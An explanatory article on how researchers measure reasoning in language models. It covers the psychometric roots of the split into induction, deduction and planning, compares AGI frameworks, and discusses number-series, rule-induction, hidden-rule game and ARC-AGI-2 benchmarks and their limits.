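# Measuring reasoning in language models with inductive, deductive and planning tasks

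## What is measured, and why reasoning is split into kinds

A language model is a computer program that developers train on very large amounts of text to predict how a text continues, one piece at a time. With further training, it answers questions and follows instructions. Researchers mostly measure how well such a model reasons by giving it short puzzles and counting the right answers. They sort the puzzles by the kind of reasoning each seems to require, and three kinds recur: induction, deduction and planning.

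In a typical induction puzzle, the solver sees a series of numbers, such as 2, 4, 8, and has to give the next one. This means finding a rule that fits the numbers shown and applying it to one not shown. Most people answer 16, because each number is double the one before. The answer is never certain, because more than one rule can fit the same numbers. The gaps in this series are 2 and 4, so a solver who expects the next gap to be 6 will answer 14, which also fits.

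Deduction puzzles often take the form of a syllogism, an argument with two premises and a conclusion. For example, a solver might be told that every plant in the greenhouse is a fern and that no fern has flowers, then asked whether it follows that no plant in the greenhouse has flowers. It does, because the conclusion could not be false while both premises were true. The solver only has to check this, and does not need to know any botany or believe the premises.

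A common planning puzzle uses blocks. A red block stands on a blue one, and a green block stands beside them on the table. The solver may move one block at a time, and only a block with nothing on top of it. The goal is a single tower with green at the bottom, blue in the middle and red on top. The solver can build it in three moves by putting red on the table, blue on green, and then red on blue. Each move is simple, but a solver who starts by putting red on green will need at least four moves, so looking ahead helps.

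### The basic terms

Induction is finding a general rule from particular cases. Deduction is drawing a conclusion that must be true if the premises are true. Planning is finding a sequence of actions that leads from a starting state to a goal. A working definition of reasoning that covers all three is drawing conclusions or choosing steps from given information when recall alone would not supply the answer. The condition about recall is important for language models because their training text contains far more puzzles than any person has seen. A model may continue 2, 4, 8 correctly because the series is familiar.

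Researchers divide reasoning into kinds, called components. A narrow task is a test with a fixed format, such as number series or block stacking. A benchmark is a set of test items with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare models. Some of those models are reasoning models, which are language models trained to write out a long chain of intermediate steps before answering. A model may also be tested with a harness, the software that supplies its memory, tools and instructions. Some researchers report the component scores side by side, while others combine them into a composite score, usually a weighted sum.

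Psychologists use the word construct for an ability that a test is meant to measure but that no one can observe directly. Reasoning ability is a construct because we can observe only answers. To operationalise a construct is to choose what observable performance counts as evidence of it, such as the share of fifty syllogisms that a model judges correctly. Construct validity is the degree to which the evidence supports reading the score as a measure of the construct.

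*Taxonomy of cognitive abilities and measures for assessing artificial intelligence and robotics*, a chapter the psychologist Patrick Kyllonen wrote for the OECD, describes the main ways construct validity can fail. A test may measure something it was not meant to, as when a pupil gets a mathematics question wrong because they cannot read the diagram. It may also cover only part of the construct. Vocabulary, for example, is a useful sign of verbal ability, but verbal ability also includes understanding a paragraph. Finally, teaching to the test can raise scores without improving the ability being tested. Language models have a similar problem, called contamination, when their training data contains test items or close copies of them.

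### Where the split comes from

The division of reasoning into kinds comes largely from a century of intelligence testing in people. In 1904 Charles Spearman compared scores on a range of school-like tests and found that people who did well on one tended to do well on the others. The pattern has held for almost every sort of cognitive test. Spearman explained it by a general latent factor, an unobserved variable that researchers infer from how scores on different tests rise and fall together. In 1938 Louis Thurstone gave college students a broader set of tests and also found smaller clusters of correlated tests, which he took to be separate abilities, including reasoning, number facility and associative memory.

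The two findings turned out to be compatible. A score can depend on a general factor, a narrower group factor and something peculiar to the test, all at the same time. For one person taking one test, the simplest version is

score = a·G + b·F + u

where G is the person's general ability, F is the person's standing on a group factor such as fluid reasoning, and u is whatever this test alone picks up, including luck. The weights a and b belong to the test. Kyllonen puts the general factor's share of the differences between people at 30 to 70% for any given test. If the three parts are uncorrelated and the scores standardised, that share is a squared, so a lies between about 0.55 and 0.84. Much of what a syllogism test measures in people is therefore the same thing that a vocabulary test measures.

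In 1966, John Horn and Raymond Cattell separated two large factors, fluid ability (reasoning under novel conditions) and crystallised ability (knowledge a person has taken in from their culture). John Carroll reanalysed 460 datasets and in 1993 published a hierarchy with three levels. General intelligence is at the top, with eight broad abilities below it, each covering between 4 and 14 narrow ones. Under fluid intelligence, Carroll listed induction, general sequential reasoning, quantitative reasoning and speed of reasoning. General sequential reasoning is close to what logicians call deduction, and syllogisms are a common test of it. In 2001, Kevin McGrew and Richard Woodcock merged Carroll's scheme with Horn and Cattell's to form Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory. Much of the testing of children in schools now relies on it.

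Induction and deduction therefore have some statistical support as separate abilities, at least in people, though how much is disputed. Critics whose objections Kyllonen reviews hold that CHC includes too many abilities on too little evidence, and that the general factor often explains more of a score than the narrower factors do. The model also depends on Carroll's judgement, since he decided which clusters from different datasets were the same ability largely by looking at how much the content of the tests overlapped. Wendy Johnson, who helped to develop a rival model built on verbal, perceptual and image-rotation factors, has said that "factor analysis spits back at us only what we put into it". Because every test draws on more than one ability, no analysis of the scores can isolate a single ability.

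Classifying particular tasks still involves discretion. Kyllonen gives number series as a standard example of induction when discussing fluid ability, but the Woodcock-Johnson IV, a commercial battery built around CHC, places its number series test under quantitative reasoning. In the newer fifth edition, the publisher, Riverside Insights, classifies verbal analogies partly as induction and partly as knowledge of words.

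### Planning has a separate history

Carroll's list under fluid intelligence does not include planning. Miller's (2014) chart of the Woodcock-Johnson IV, in *Using the WJ IV Cognitive, Oral Language, and Achievement Tests in Research*, lists induction, general sequential reasoning and quantitative reasoning under fluid reasoning, but not planning. Kyllonen's tables show that CHC does not group planning with induction and deduction, but they abbreviate some of the longer lists under other broad abilities, so they do not establish whether CHC includes a planning factor elsewhere. A lack of tests cannot fully explain why planning is missing from these lists, because the US Army Air Force was already writing tests of planning and foresight during the Second World War.

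Psychologists have usually studied planning as an executive function, one of the abilities people use to direct their behaviour towards a goal. Others include working memory, inhibition (holding back a habitual response) and shifting attention between tasks. In *Do Intellectually Gifted Children Have Better Planning Skills?*, Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2025) describe a factor study that found planning to be distinct from these three, correlating 0.39 with working memory, 0.27 with inhibition and 0.16 with shifting. Their own work uses PASS theory, which divides intelligence into planning, attention, and simultaneous and successive processing, and so ranks planning higher than CHC does. The second edition of the Kaufman Assessment Battery for Children, published in 2004, draws on both CHC and an older neuropsychological tradition, and includes a measure named for both fluid reasoning and planning.

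Planning also may not be a single ability. Cheng and colleagues use the Soviet psychologist Alexei Leontjev's distinction between three levels. Choosing a degree with a career in mind is activity planning, drawing up a weekly timetable before exams is action planning, and highlighting key terms while reading is operational planning. The block puzzle is closest to action planning. Activity planning extends over months or years, so a short test can hardly measure it, and Cheng and colleagues did not try.

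They did compare the other two levels, in 35 intellectually gifted Chinese children and 39 others of about the same age, averaging nearly 13. The gifted children did better at Crack the Code, the test of action planning, and differences in processing speed, working memory or attention did not explain their lead. They also did better on one of the three tests of operational planning, in which children join numbers and letters in order against the clock, but their greater speed explained that difference. The samples are small, but the two planning tests seem to have measured rather different things.

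Crack the Code is a puzzle in the style of the board game Mastermind. The child sees a few rows of coloured chips, each labelled with the number of chips in the right position, and has to work out the correct order. Someone who didn't know how the puzzle had been classified might well call it deduction, since the answer follows from the clues.

There is similar uncertainty about the Tower of London, the best-known planning test in clinical psychology, in which the solver rearranges coloured balls on pegs to match a target. *Two Markov Solution Process Models for the Assessment of Planning in Problem Solving* reports that researchers still disagree about whether the test measures high-level control of thought, a lower-level procedural skill or the load on working memory. The scoring method, such as counting the problems solved or timing how long the solver takes to make the first move, may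 even change what the test measures.

### Two current frameworks compared

Researchers who measure language models draw on both traditions and combine them in different ways. Two recent frameworks, for example, are meant to measure progress towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI with the full range of human cognitive abilities. Both divide cognition into ten parts.

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) start from CHC in *A Definition of AGI*. One of their ten parts is "on-the-spot reasoning", which they define as the deliberate but flexible control of attention to solve novel problems that habits and learned routines alone cannot solve. In the introduction they mention only deduction and induction as ways to test it, but their full list has five components, which they weight unequally in the final score: deduction, induction, theory of mind, planning and adaptation.

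Theory of mind is the ability to attribute mental states to others. In the paper's sample item, Mary picks up a can of Pringles in a supermarket and walks to the cashier. The can contains mouldy chips, and the question is whether she is likely to know this. The paper's test for adaptation is the Wisconsin Card Sorting test, in which the solver sorts cards by an unstated rule and is told only whether each choice was right. This is an induction task with feedback under the paper's own definition of induction, which is discovering the rules that determine how something behaves.

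The planning item has a similar overlap, because its answer is a plan but every step towards it is a deduction. A traveller has 14 days for three cities and wants 4 days in London, 5 in Bucharest and 7 in Reykjavik. Direct flights connect London with each of the other two cities, but not Bucharest with Reykjavik. The traveller must also meet a friend in Bucharest between days 10 and 14. The stays add up to 16 days, so each of the two travel days has to count for both cities. London must come in the middle, because only London connects to both of the others. Bucharest must come last so that the traveller can meet the friend. That leaves Reykjavik on days 1 to 7, London on days 7 to 10 and Bucharest on days 10 to 14.

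The second framework, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), comes from Google DeepMind. It draws more widely on psychology and neuroscience and does not build on CHC. It lists five kinds of reasoning: deductive, inductive, abductive, analogical and mathematical. Abduction is inference to the best or most likely explanation of what one has observed. Analogy uses a known similarity between two situations to draw conclusions about the less familiar one. The framework puts planning among the executive functions, where psychologists have usually put it, and theory of mind under social cognition. It classes fluid reasoning, the category from which the split between induction and deduction came, as a form of problem solving that mixes deduction, induction and abduction. It treats problem solving as a composite faculty that draws on several others.

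| | Fluid reasoning in CHC | Hendrycks and colleagues | Burnell and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deduction | Included, as general sequential reasoning | On-the-spot reasoning | Reasoning |
| Induction | Included | On-the-spot reasoning | Reasoning |
| Planning | Not listed | On-the-spot reasoning | Executive functions |
| Mathematics | Included, as quantitative reasoning | A separate part of the ten | Reasoning, and again under problem solving |
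| Analogy | No entry of its own | No entry of its own | Reasoning |
| Abduction | No entry of its own | No entry of its own | Reasoning |
| Theory of mind | Not listed | On-the-spot reasoning | Social cognition |
| Adaptation to feedback | Not listed | On-the-spot reasoning | No entry of that name; cognitive flexibility, an executive function, is close |

Only deduction and induction count as reasoning in all three columns, so the same answers from a model can be interpreted differently depending on the scheme. Under the scheme of Hendrycks and colleagues, a model that judges syllogisms well but stacks blocks badly has a weakness in reasoning. Under DeepMind's scheme, its reasoning may be sound and the weakness lies in its executive functions.

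Even a single framework can put similar tasks in different categories. Hendrycks and colleagues test spatial scanning, which they class as visual processing, by asking for a path to the centre of a maze. But such a path is also a sequence of moves from a starting state to a goal, as in a planning task.

The two groups also define reasoning differently. For Hendrycks and colleagues, a problem calls for on-the-spot reasoning if learned routines are not enough to solve it. Whether a problem qualifies therefore depends partly on what the solver has already learned, which is hard to establish for a model with an enormous and often undisclosed body of training text. Burnell and colleagues define reasoning as drawing valid conclusions by applying logical principles or making inferences, and add that automatic pattern matching would not normally qualify. They also state that their taxonomy describes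 what a system can accomplish and leaves open how it does so. This is in tension with excluding pattern matching, because whether a model matched a pattern or drew an inference depends on how it reached its answer, which cannot be determined from a score for right answers.

### A finer division

Other researchers have cut much smaller pieces. Cui, Jiang and colleagues, in *Measuring the Unmeasurable*, a paper for the 2026 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), present a benchmark called CogProbe with five capabilities and 16 operations. They started from ACT-R, a computer model of human thinking that divides the mind into interacting modules, and added operations from other psychological theories. The five capabilities contain the following operations:

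- Goal setting: task identification and goal decomposition
- Retrieval of declarative knowledge: factual recall and episodic memory
- Procedural rule execution: classification, rule execution, logical deduction, causal reasoning and mathematical computation
- Association and analogy: association, analogy and inductive reasoning
- Metacognitive monitoring, which is keeping watch over one's own thinking: self-checking, rationality evaluation, error correction and working memory update

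Cui and colleagues place deduction and induction, which the other schemes group together, under different capabilities. They class deduction with arithmetic, as carrying out rules, and induction with free association. Planning is no longer a separate category. To fill the goal decomposition category, they rewrote the planning problems in PlanBench, an existing dataset, so that the model has to identify the subgoals. Their opening example is a request for a week in Kyoto on $1,500, with a guesthouse, vegetarian meals, shrines, a tea ceremony and cherry blossom. They break this task, which most people would call planning, into recall, goal decomposition, computation, deduction and other operations.

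They describe their components as orthogonal, or independent of one another. The theory behind the taxonomy gives them reason to expect this, but people's scores on different cognitive tests are nearly always positively correlated, which is a reason for doubt. The benchmark's design also makes full independence unlikely for at least four of the operations, because the items for the metacognitive group come from the model's answers to the other tasks. The authors note that scores on these items depend on how well the model does the underlying task.

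### What the three-part split leaves out

Twenty years before these frameworks, Powers and Dwyer (2003) tried to define what a test of reasoning should measure. They were researchers at the Educational Testing Service (ETS), the American organisation that runs the GRE admissions test for graduate schools. In *Toward Specifying a Construct of Reasoning*, they listed features worth considering but did not offer a single definition. Their main conclusion was that "there is no single construct of reasoning", and that any of several formulations may serve equally well, depending on the context and what the user wants to know.

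The later frameworks fit that conclusion better than they fit the idea that reasoning has a fixed set of parts. Induction and deduction have a stronger case for inclusion than planning, because human data support them and every scheme above includes them. Planning is a defensible addition, since a model has to order its actions to work through a long task, but counting it as reasoning is a decision about what to measure. A researcher who wanted to know whether a model could diagnose faults in machinery would have good reason to test abduction instead.

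Abduction is the most obvious omission from the three-part split. Kyllonen gives an example from a retired GRE form. Freezing food uses energy, so many people keep their freezers half empty and use them only for food that was already frozen when they bought it. Yet half-empty freezers often use more energy than full ones. The solver has to pick the explanation that resolves this puzzle. Unlike the premises of a syllogism, these facts don't guarantee the right answer, and there is no series to continue. The split also has no separate category for analogy, reasoning about what other people believe, or the self-monitoring that Cui and colleagues test, such as noticing and correcting one's own mistakes.

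Convenience probably influences which kinds of reasoning are still tested. A computer can generate number series, syllogisms and block puzzles by the thousand and mark the answers automatically. For a block puzzle, it replays the moves and checks the final tower. The GRE item is easy to mark only because it supplies five explanations to choose from. Without them, a solver would have to recall what it knows about freezers and propose an explanation, and someone would have to judge how good it was.

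## Sequence continuation and other tests of induction

Number series need almost no language, so researchers use them on people and models alike. The following item comes from *Fundamental Reasoning Paradigms Induce Out-of-Domain Generalization in Language Models* (2026):

2, 5, 20, 23, 26, 104, 107, 110, 440, 443, ?

A solver might start with the gaps between neighbouring terms, which are 3, 15, 3, 3, 78, 3, 3, 330 and 3. Most of them are 3, so adding 3 is probably part of the rule. The large gaps come at the second, fifth and eighth steps, where the new term is four times the old one, so the rule may be to add 3, multiply by 4, add 3, and repeat. The solver checks this rule against all nine steps and finds that it fits. The tenth step begins a new round by adding 3, so the answer is 446.

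Checking is necessary because a wrong rule can fit several terms. Someone who read only 2, 5, 20, 23 could reasonably think the series alternates between adding 3 and multiplying by 4. The fifth term would then be 92, but it is 26.

Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that Meta released in 2024, failed this item, but a copy trained further on inductive tasks and another trained on deductive tasks both solved it. One item is weak evidence, but the success of the copy trained on deductive tasks is not very surprising. Noticing a pattern and proposing a rule take induction, but checking and extending the rule only require applying it, which is deduction.

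### Why the answer is never forced

Consider the series 1, 2, 4, 8, 16. Nearly everyone continues it with 32, by doubling. But the gaps between the terms are 1, 2, 4, 8, the gaps between those are 1, 2, 4, the next row is 1, 2, and the last is a single 1. A solver who assumes that this last row stays at 1 can work back up, getting 3, then 7, then 15, and finally 31 as the next term of the series. The rule behind that answer is a fourth-degree polynomial, where n is the position in the series:

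p(n) = (n⁴ − 6n³ + 23n² − 18n + 24) / 24

The sequence 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 31 arises naturally in geometry. For n from 1 to 6, it gives the number of regions inside a circle when straight lines join every pair of n points on the circle. The points must be placed so that no three lines cross at the same point inside.

A solver could justify any other number too. To make the sixth term x, add this to the polynomial:

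(x − 31) · (n − 1)(n − 2)(n − 3)(n − 4)(n − 5) / 120

The extra part is zero for the first five terms and equals x − 31 at the sixth. Showing more terms rules out some of these formulas but always leaves infinitely many. With x = 32, for example, the polynomial matches doubling for six terms and then gives 63 instead of 64.

### Preferring the shortest description

The usual remedy is to prefer the rule with the shortest description. In its most common form, known as the minimum description length principle, the solver chooses the rule that minimises

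L(rule) + L(data given rule)

where L is a length in bits. The first part is the cost of writing down the rule. The second is the cost of whatever someone who already knew the rule would still need in order to reproduce the data, such as a list of exceptions.

Suppose the series is 1, 2, 4, 8, 17, 32, 64. Listing seven numbers at 7 bits each takes 49 bits. If "start at 1 and double" takes 12 bits in some agreed code, the solver needs another 3 bits to say which term is the exception and 7 to give its value, making 22 in all. A sixth-degree polynomial would fit all seven terms, but writing down its seven coefficients would save little or nothing compared with the list. By this principle, doubling is therefore the better explanation, and the 17 is probably a misprint.

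A random list of numbers usually has no description shorter than the list itself, so the right answer is that there is no rule. *The Idola Tribus of AI* (2025) tested language models on number series and found that they tend to perceive order where none exists. If every series in a test has a rule, the test cannot detect this tendency and may even give higher scores to models that have it.

The remedy also has a weakness, because the length of a description depends on the language. In school algebra, 2ⁿ⁻¹ is far shorter than the polynomial above, but in a language with a single command for counting the regions of a cut circle, the two rules would be about equally short. Mathematicians have proved that switching between general-purpose programming languages changes the length of the shortest description of any data by at most a fixed number of bits, roughly the length of a program that translates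 between them. This is reassuring for a million data points, but for five small numbers the translator may well be longer than the competing descriptions combined.

An answer key that gives 32 therefore reflects a preference about which operations count as simple. Someone who answers 31 loses the mark without having made a mistake in reasoning. The score depends partly on the solver's skill at finding rules and partly on whether the solver and the test writer agree on what is simple.

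A preference for short rules amounts to a set of prior beliefs. If a solver gives each rule a prior probability of 2 to the power −L(rule), the rule that gives the shortest total description is also the most probable given the data. Some researchers measure such preferences directly. *Concept Generalization in Humans and Large Language Models* (2025) uses the number game, in which the player sees a few numbers from an unstated set and judges which others belong to it. After seeing 10, a player may follow a rule and accept other even numbers, or may accept 11 more readily than 15 because it is closer to 10. The study fits a Bayesian model to people and to language models to estimate how far each leans towards rules or towards similarity, neither of which is an error.

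### Finding a rule and applying it

A model can find the right rule and still get the answer wrong through a slip in arithmetic. In *Inductive or Deductive?*, Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2024), computer scientists at the University of California, Los Angeles and Amazon, tried to separate finding a rule from applying it. In their method, SolverLearner, the model sees some examples and writes a computer program that captures the rule. A code interpreter then runs the program on new questions, so the model never has to apply its own rule.

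One of the tasks was addition in an unfamiliar number base. The prompt states that the base is unknown and gives examples such as 76 + 76 = 174. In the last column, 6 and 6 make twelve, but the sum shows a 4 and a carry, so the base must be 8. In that base 36 + 33 is 71. The researchers compared several conditions, using 1,000 two-digit sums. For GPT-4, in a version from November 2023, the percentages of correct answers were:

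| Base | Base stated, no examples | Eight examples, model answers directly | Eight examples, model writes a program |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 60.0 | 25.5 | 100 |
| 9 | 69.7 | 26.8 | 100 |
| 10 | 99.9 | 54.5 | 100 |
| 11 | 55.1 | 26.4 | 100 |
| 16 | 81.9 | 43.1 | 100 |

The last column suggests that GPT-4 could identify the base and that most of its errors came later. A further test with the weaker GPT-3.5 supports this reading. When GPT-3.5 was given the same working code as the interpreter and told to carry it out itself, it got 39.8% of the base-8 sums right, while the interpreter got all of them. The middle column, which shows the ordinary test of induction, would on its own have suggested that GPT-4 was poor at induction.

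Cheng, Yang and colleagues concluded that language models are very good at induction and weaker at deduction, by which they meant following a stated rule. Their tables support this less firmly than the abstract implies. The study had 20 conditions: five number bases, five word orders in an altered English, seven ways of assigning compass directions to a map, and three ciphers. With SolverLearner, GPT-4 scored perfectly in all 20, Claude 3 Sonnet in 15 and GPT-3.5 in 11. In base 8, Claude 3 Sonnet showed the opposite pattern, scoring 71% when told the base and zero when it had to write a program from examples.

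The map task also makes deduction look worse than it was. GPT-4 had to give the coordinates of three objects in a room. Without examples, it placed all three correctly in only 11.9% of rooms, even when north was up as usual. With eight examples, it scored 100%. But the prompt without examples gives the size of the room and the direction of each object, and omits that each object stands at the midpoint of a wall. The examples show this, and GPT-4 could not have deduced it without them.

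The induction was easier than it may appear, because the prompt narrowed the choice to number bases. Without that hint, 76 + 76 = 174 also fits the rule "add as usual, then add 22", which makes 36 + 33 equal 91. More examples would eliminate this rule, but not every alternative. The researchers acknowledge the problem in their discussion of limitations, noting that infinitely many quadratic curves pass through any two points. Their result shows that GPT-4 could pick the right member of a familiar family of rules, which is a much smaller achievement than finding a rule without knowing what kind to look for.

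Later work did not find the same advantage on a wider range of rules. *MIR-Bench* (2025) tested SolverLearner on 300 functions with six models, giving them between 16 and 1,024 examples. The results varied by model and were not necessarily better than direct answering. Extra examples also helped SolverLearner much less than they helped direct answering.

*MatheMagic* (2025) separates the two abilities in a simpler way. It changes the rules of mathematics and asks the same questions with and without a description of the change. Without the description, GPT-5 scored 19.8% with no examples, 73.3% with eight, 83.3% with 64 and 87.2% with 512. Most of the other models also scored between 17% and 20% with no examples, so models can apparently get about a fifth of the marks without induction. With 512 examples, the older GPT-4o-mini reached only 47.2%.

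### Rules with a provable answer

Another way to deal with ambiguous examples is to restrict the possible rules so tightly that only one fits, as *InductionBench* (Hua, Wong and colleagues, 2025) does with strings of letters. A hidden function replaces or deletes letters depending on their neighbours, and the model has to work out the function from pairs of inputs and outputs.

One such rule is that an a becomes b when it comes after b. This is ambiguous, because "after b" could refer to the original string or to the one being written. Given the input baa, a rule that depends on the input changes only the first a, so the output is bba. A rule that depends on the output changes both, because the second a follows a b once the first has changed, so the output is bbb. The benchmark includes both types, along with a third that depends on the output to the right.

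The prompt gives the type of function, the letters it uses and the length, k, of the stretch of text it depends on. With this information, a known set of examples is enough to identify the function. For the type where that stretch is part of the input, the set consists of every string of up to k letters. There are six such strings with two letters and k = 2, and 340 with four letters and k = 4. Each function also has exactly one shortest set of rules, which is the answer key. The task still involves a preference for short descriptions, but the solver now knows about it and knows the notation that determines what counts as short.

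Hua and colleagues measured recall, precision and compatibility. Recall is the share of the true rules that the model found, and precision is the share of its proposed rules that were true. Compatibility is the share of functions for which the proposed rules reproduced every example in the prompt. A model could score perfectly on compatibility by turning each example into a separate rule, but its precision would be very low.

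In a hard setting (four letters, k = 4, three rules per function and twice the necessary number of examples), GPT-4o found 10% to 17% of the rules, depending on the type of function, while the reasoning model o3-mini found 63% to 73%. o3-mini was also the only one of the six models whose rules reproduced all the examples for any function, and it did so for 5 of 30. That share is much lower than the share of rules it found, which is understandable, since missing one rule out of three is enough to get some of the several hundred examples wrong.

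Raising k made the task much harder, while adding letters to the alphabet had little effect. Extra examples made the models perform worse, even though the original set already determines the answer. Repeating the same examples lowered performance less than adding new ones, so prompt length was not the main cause. Hua and colleagues took this as a sign that the models were not really refining a hypothesis. But part of the drop may come from the compatibility measure, which gets stricter with every new example. Rules that cover only the cases in a small sample can pass on that sample and fail on a larger one.

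The overall score is also sensitive to how the settings are weighted. On the benchmark's 1,080-question leaderboard, o3-mini's compatibility is 5.69% when settings with more possible contexts get more weight, and 33.93% when the researchers use the logarithms of those weights instead.

These results are for models from early 2025 working without tools. Fast algorithms for learning all three types of function already exist, so a model that could write and run code might simply implement one. Hua and colleagues advise against allowing this because the task would no longer test the model's own induction. SolverLearner, by contrast, tested induction by having the model write a program, but that program expressed a rule the model had already found.

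### Games with hidden rules

The large lead of o3-mini over GPT-4o suggests that training a model to reason at length improves its induction. Jin, Luo and colleagues (2025) came to the opposite conclusion in *Reasoning Can Hurt the Inductive Abilities of Large Language Models*. They showed eight models, four of them reasoning models, short transcripts of play and asked them to state the rules of the game.

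The games were altered versions of chess, Texas Hold'em poker, blackjack and a dice game. Each mixed normal rules, which were close to the usual ones, with special rules that the researchers invented. In chess, a special piece might move any number of squares in a straight line and then one square diagonally. In the dice game, a pair with a third die differing by exactly one, such as 4-4-5, might beat an ordinary pair. The chess transcripts used four of six normal rules and four of six special ones, which gives 15 × 15 = 225 combinations.

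Most models identified more than 90% of the normal rules. On one of the special chess rules, the non-reasoning models GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 scored between 55% and 65%, while the reasoning models scored below 25%. The other games showed similar gaps. The normal rules may have been easy because the models already knew them, so the special rules are the better test of induction.

The researchers found that the reasoning models failed most often by forcing arithmetic onto things that are not numbers, such as chess pieces or card suits. This accounted for 526 of DeepSeek-R1's 1,109 failures in chess, and for between 40% and 61% of failures across the games and the three models they analysed. Other failures came from generalising too quickly or inventing rules that the transcript did not support.

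Jin and colleagues also offer a mathematical explanation, which treats a chain of reasoning as a series of corrections to a guess. If e is the error in the guess after k steps, then, leaving aside the sign of the random term,

eₖ = (1 − γₖαₖ) eₖ₋₁ + γₖεₖ

Here α, between −1 and 1, is how well the step addresses the remaining error, γ is how far the model moves its guess, and ε is random noise. A well-aimed step shrinks the error, a step with negative α enlarges it, and every step adds some noise. They argue that the expected squared error therefore falls at first and later rises, so a chain of reasoning has a best length.

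The equation alone does not imply that the error falls and then rises. If γ stays constant and α and ε are drawn independently from the same distributions at every step, the expected squared error moves in only one direction, either settling towards a fixed level or growing without limit. For it to fall and then rise, something has to change between steps, for example if later steps are aimed worse than earlier ones. There is also little reason to blame length, since stopping too early or too late explained less than 8% of the failures they counted for every model and game.

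A more ordinary explanation for at least some of the gap between the models is their size. The four without reasoning training, GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3, Qwen2.5-Max and Grok-2, were all large. Of the four reasoning models, only o3 was a full-sized flagship. DeepSeek-R1 was a version with 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), QwQ was the same size, and Grok-3-Mini was a small version of Grok-3. The comparison therefore mixes the effect of reasoning with the effect of size.

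Marking is another difficulty, because GPT-4o, one of the models under test, decided by majority vote over three attempts whether each proposed rule matched the true one. A piece might also appear only three times in a chess transcript, which is rarely enough to single out one rule, yet a model that proposed a different rule consistent with every move would be marked wrong.

The researchers improved the reasoning models' scores without retraining them. They gave the models a template for breaking down the problem, worked examples that avoided arithmetic, and a limit of 1,000 tokens (the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes). Together these raised accuracy on several special rules in chess and dice by 20 to 40%, and the reasoning models then did better than the others in most games. The study therefore gives good evidence that smaller reasoning models of early 2025 often looked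 for the wrong kind of rule, but much weaker evidence that reasoning itself harms induction, especially given the results for o3-mini in InductionBench.

### Matrices and grids

Raven's Progressive Matrices, which the psychologist John Raven published in 1938, extend the series item to two dimensions. A typical puzzle is a three-by-three grid with the bottom right figure missing. For example, the top row might have one, two and three circles, the middle row one, two and three squares, and the bottom row one and two triangles. The number increases across each row and the shape changes down each column, so the missing figure is three triangles. Harder puzzles combine more rules, and the solver has to work out which features each rule applies to.

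The puzzles require little language or schooling, so psychologists have long used them to measure fluid ability. A language model that cannot process images needs the puzzles described in words, but a description such as "two small black triangles" already identifies the number, size, colour and shape. A person has to notice these features as part of the puzzle.

The answer options can also give away the solution. Test writers often make wrong options by changing one feature of the right one. If the correct answer is three black triangles, the wrong options might be two black triangles, three black squares and three white triangles. Most options then have three figures, most are black and most contain triangles, so a solver can find the right answer without looking at the matrix by choosing the most common value of each feature. People might do this occasionally, but a model trained on thousands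 of such puzzles could come to rely on it.

The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC-AGI), which the software engineer François Chollet introduced in 2019, avoids this by having no answer options. The solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out how each input turns into its output, and applies the same change to a new input. It must produce the whole output grid with every cell correct.

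The examples can still be ambiguous. Suppose in each pair a blue square touches the left edge of the input and the right edge of the output. The rule could be to slide the shape across or to reflect the grid, because a square looks the same either way. If the new input contains an L-shape, the two rules give different answers. ARC-AGI allows two attempts, so a solver who noticed both rules could submit both answers.

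The original set is now known as ARC-AGI-1, and The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* describes it as effectively saturated. *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) kept the format and made the tasks harder. According to Epoch AI's *ARC-AGI-2*, the new benchmark has 1,000 training tasks and public, semi-private and private evaluation sets of 120 tasks each. The designers removed tasks that a program could solve by trying huge numbers of simple rules. They added tasks in which several rules interact, the context determines which rule applies, or a shape serves as a symbol, as in a map key.

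More than 400 people tested the ARC-AGI-2 tasks. *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed*, a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes the designers as saying that people averaged 2.7 minutes per task, whereas they could often solve ARC-AGI-1 tasks almost at once. The designers kept a task only if at least two people solved it within two attempts. About nine or ten people tried each task, so the benchmark may include tasks that most of them failed, and an average person would not necessarily score close to 100%.

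### From 4% to 91% on ARC-AGI-2

ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, launched ARC-AGI-2 in March 2025 and published examples that people had solved and no leading AI system had (ARC Prize, 2025). It also runs an annual competition in which programs work offline on hidden tasks. Competition entries have a computing budget of $50 for 120 tasks, or about 42 cents each (ARC Prize, *Leaderboard*). For 2026, ARC Prize set a target of 85% on the private set (ARC Prize, *ARC-AGI-2 Competition*).

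Four teams passed it. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that Yi-Chia Chen, competing as Fields Model, came first with 91.25% in the results released on 4 December 2026. The winning score a year earlier was 24.03%. EconoTimes' *Chen’s ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) confirms that the 91.25% comes from the hidden part of the test.

Some of the lower scores are useful too, because they come from systems built on the description-length principle. CompressARC learns each puzzle separately by looking for a short description of it, with no prior training. It scored about 20 to 34% on ARC-AGI-1 and about 4% on ARC-AGI-2, according to ARC Prize's summary of the 2025 competition. AlexNot, from *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (Case and Danger, 2026), searches for the programs that best compress the examples.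 It has no neural network and costs a tiny fraction of a cent per task.

| System | Approach | Score on ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|
| CompressARC, 2025 | Shortest description, no prior training | About 4% |
| Tiny Recursive Model, 2025 | Neural network with about 7 million parameters | About 8% |
| AlexNot, 2026 | Search for programs that compress the examples | 13.33%, public set |
| Best competition entry, 2025 | Purpose-built system | 24.03%, private set |
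| Model trained from scratch, 2026 | Neural network with 76 million parameters | 35.69%, public leaderboard |
| Fields Model, 2026 | Purpose-built system | 91.25%, private set |

The sets differ, so small differences in the table mean little. But CompressARC's drop between the two benchmarks fits the earlier point about languages. A task in which a small shape is the key to the rest of the grid has a short description only in a language that includes the idea of a key. People already have that idea, and the expected answers depend on it. A search for short descriptions could also fail because it doesn't find the best one in time, and we can't tell from the scores alone which explanation is right.

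Case and Danger took a middle course by building some assumptions about perception into AlexNot's search. A combination of AlexNot and the neural system that had won the previous year scored 31.53% on the competition leaderboard.

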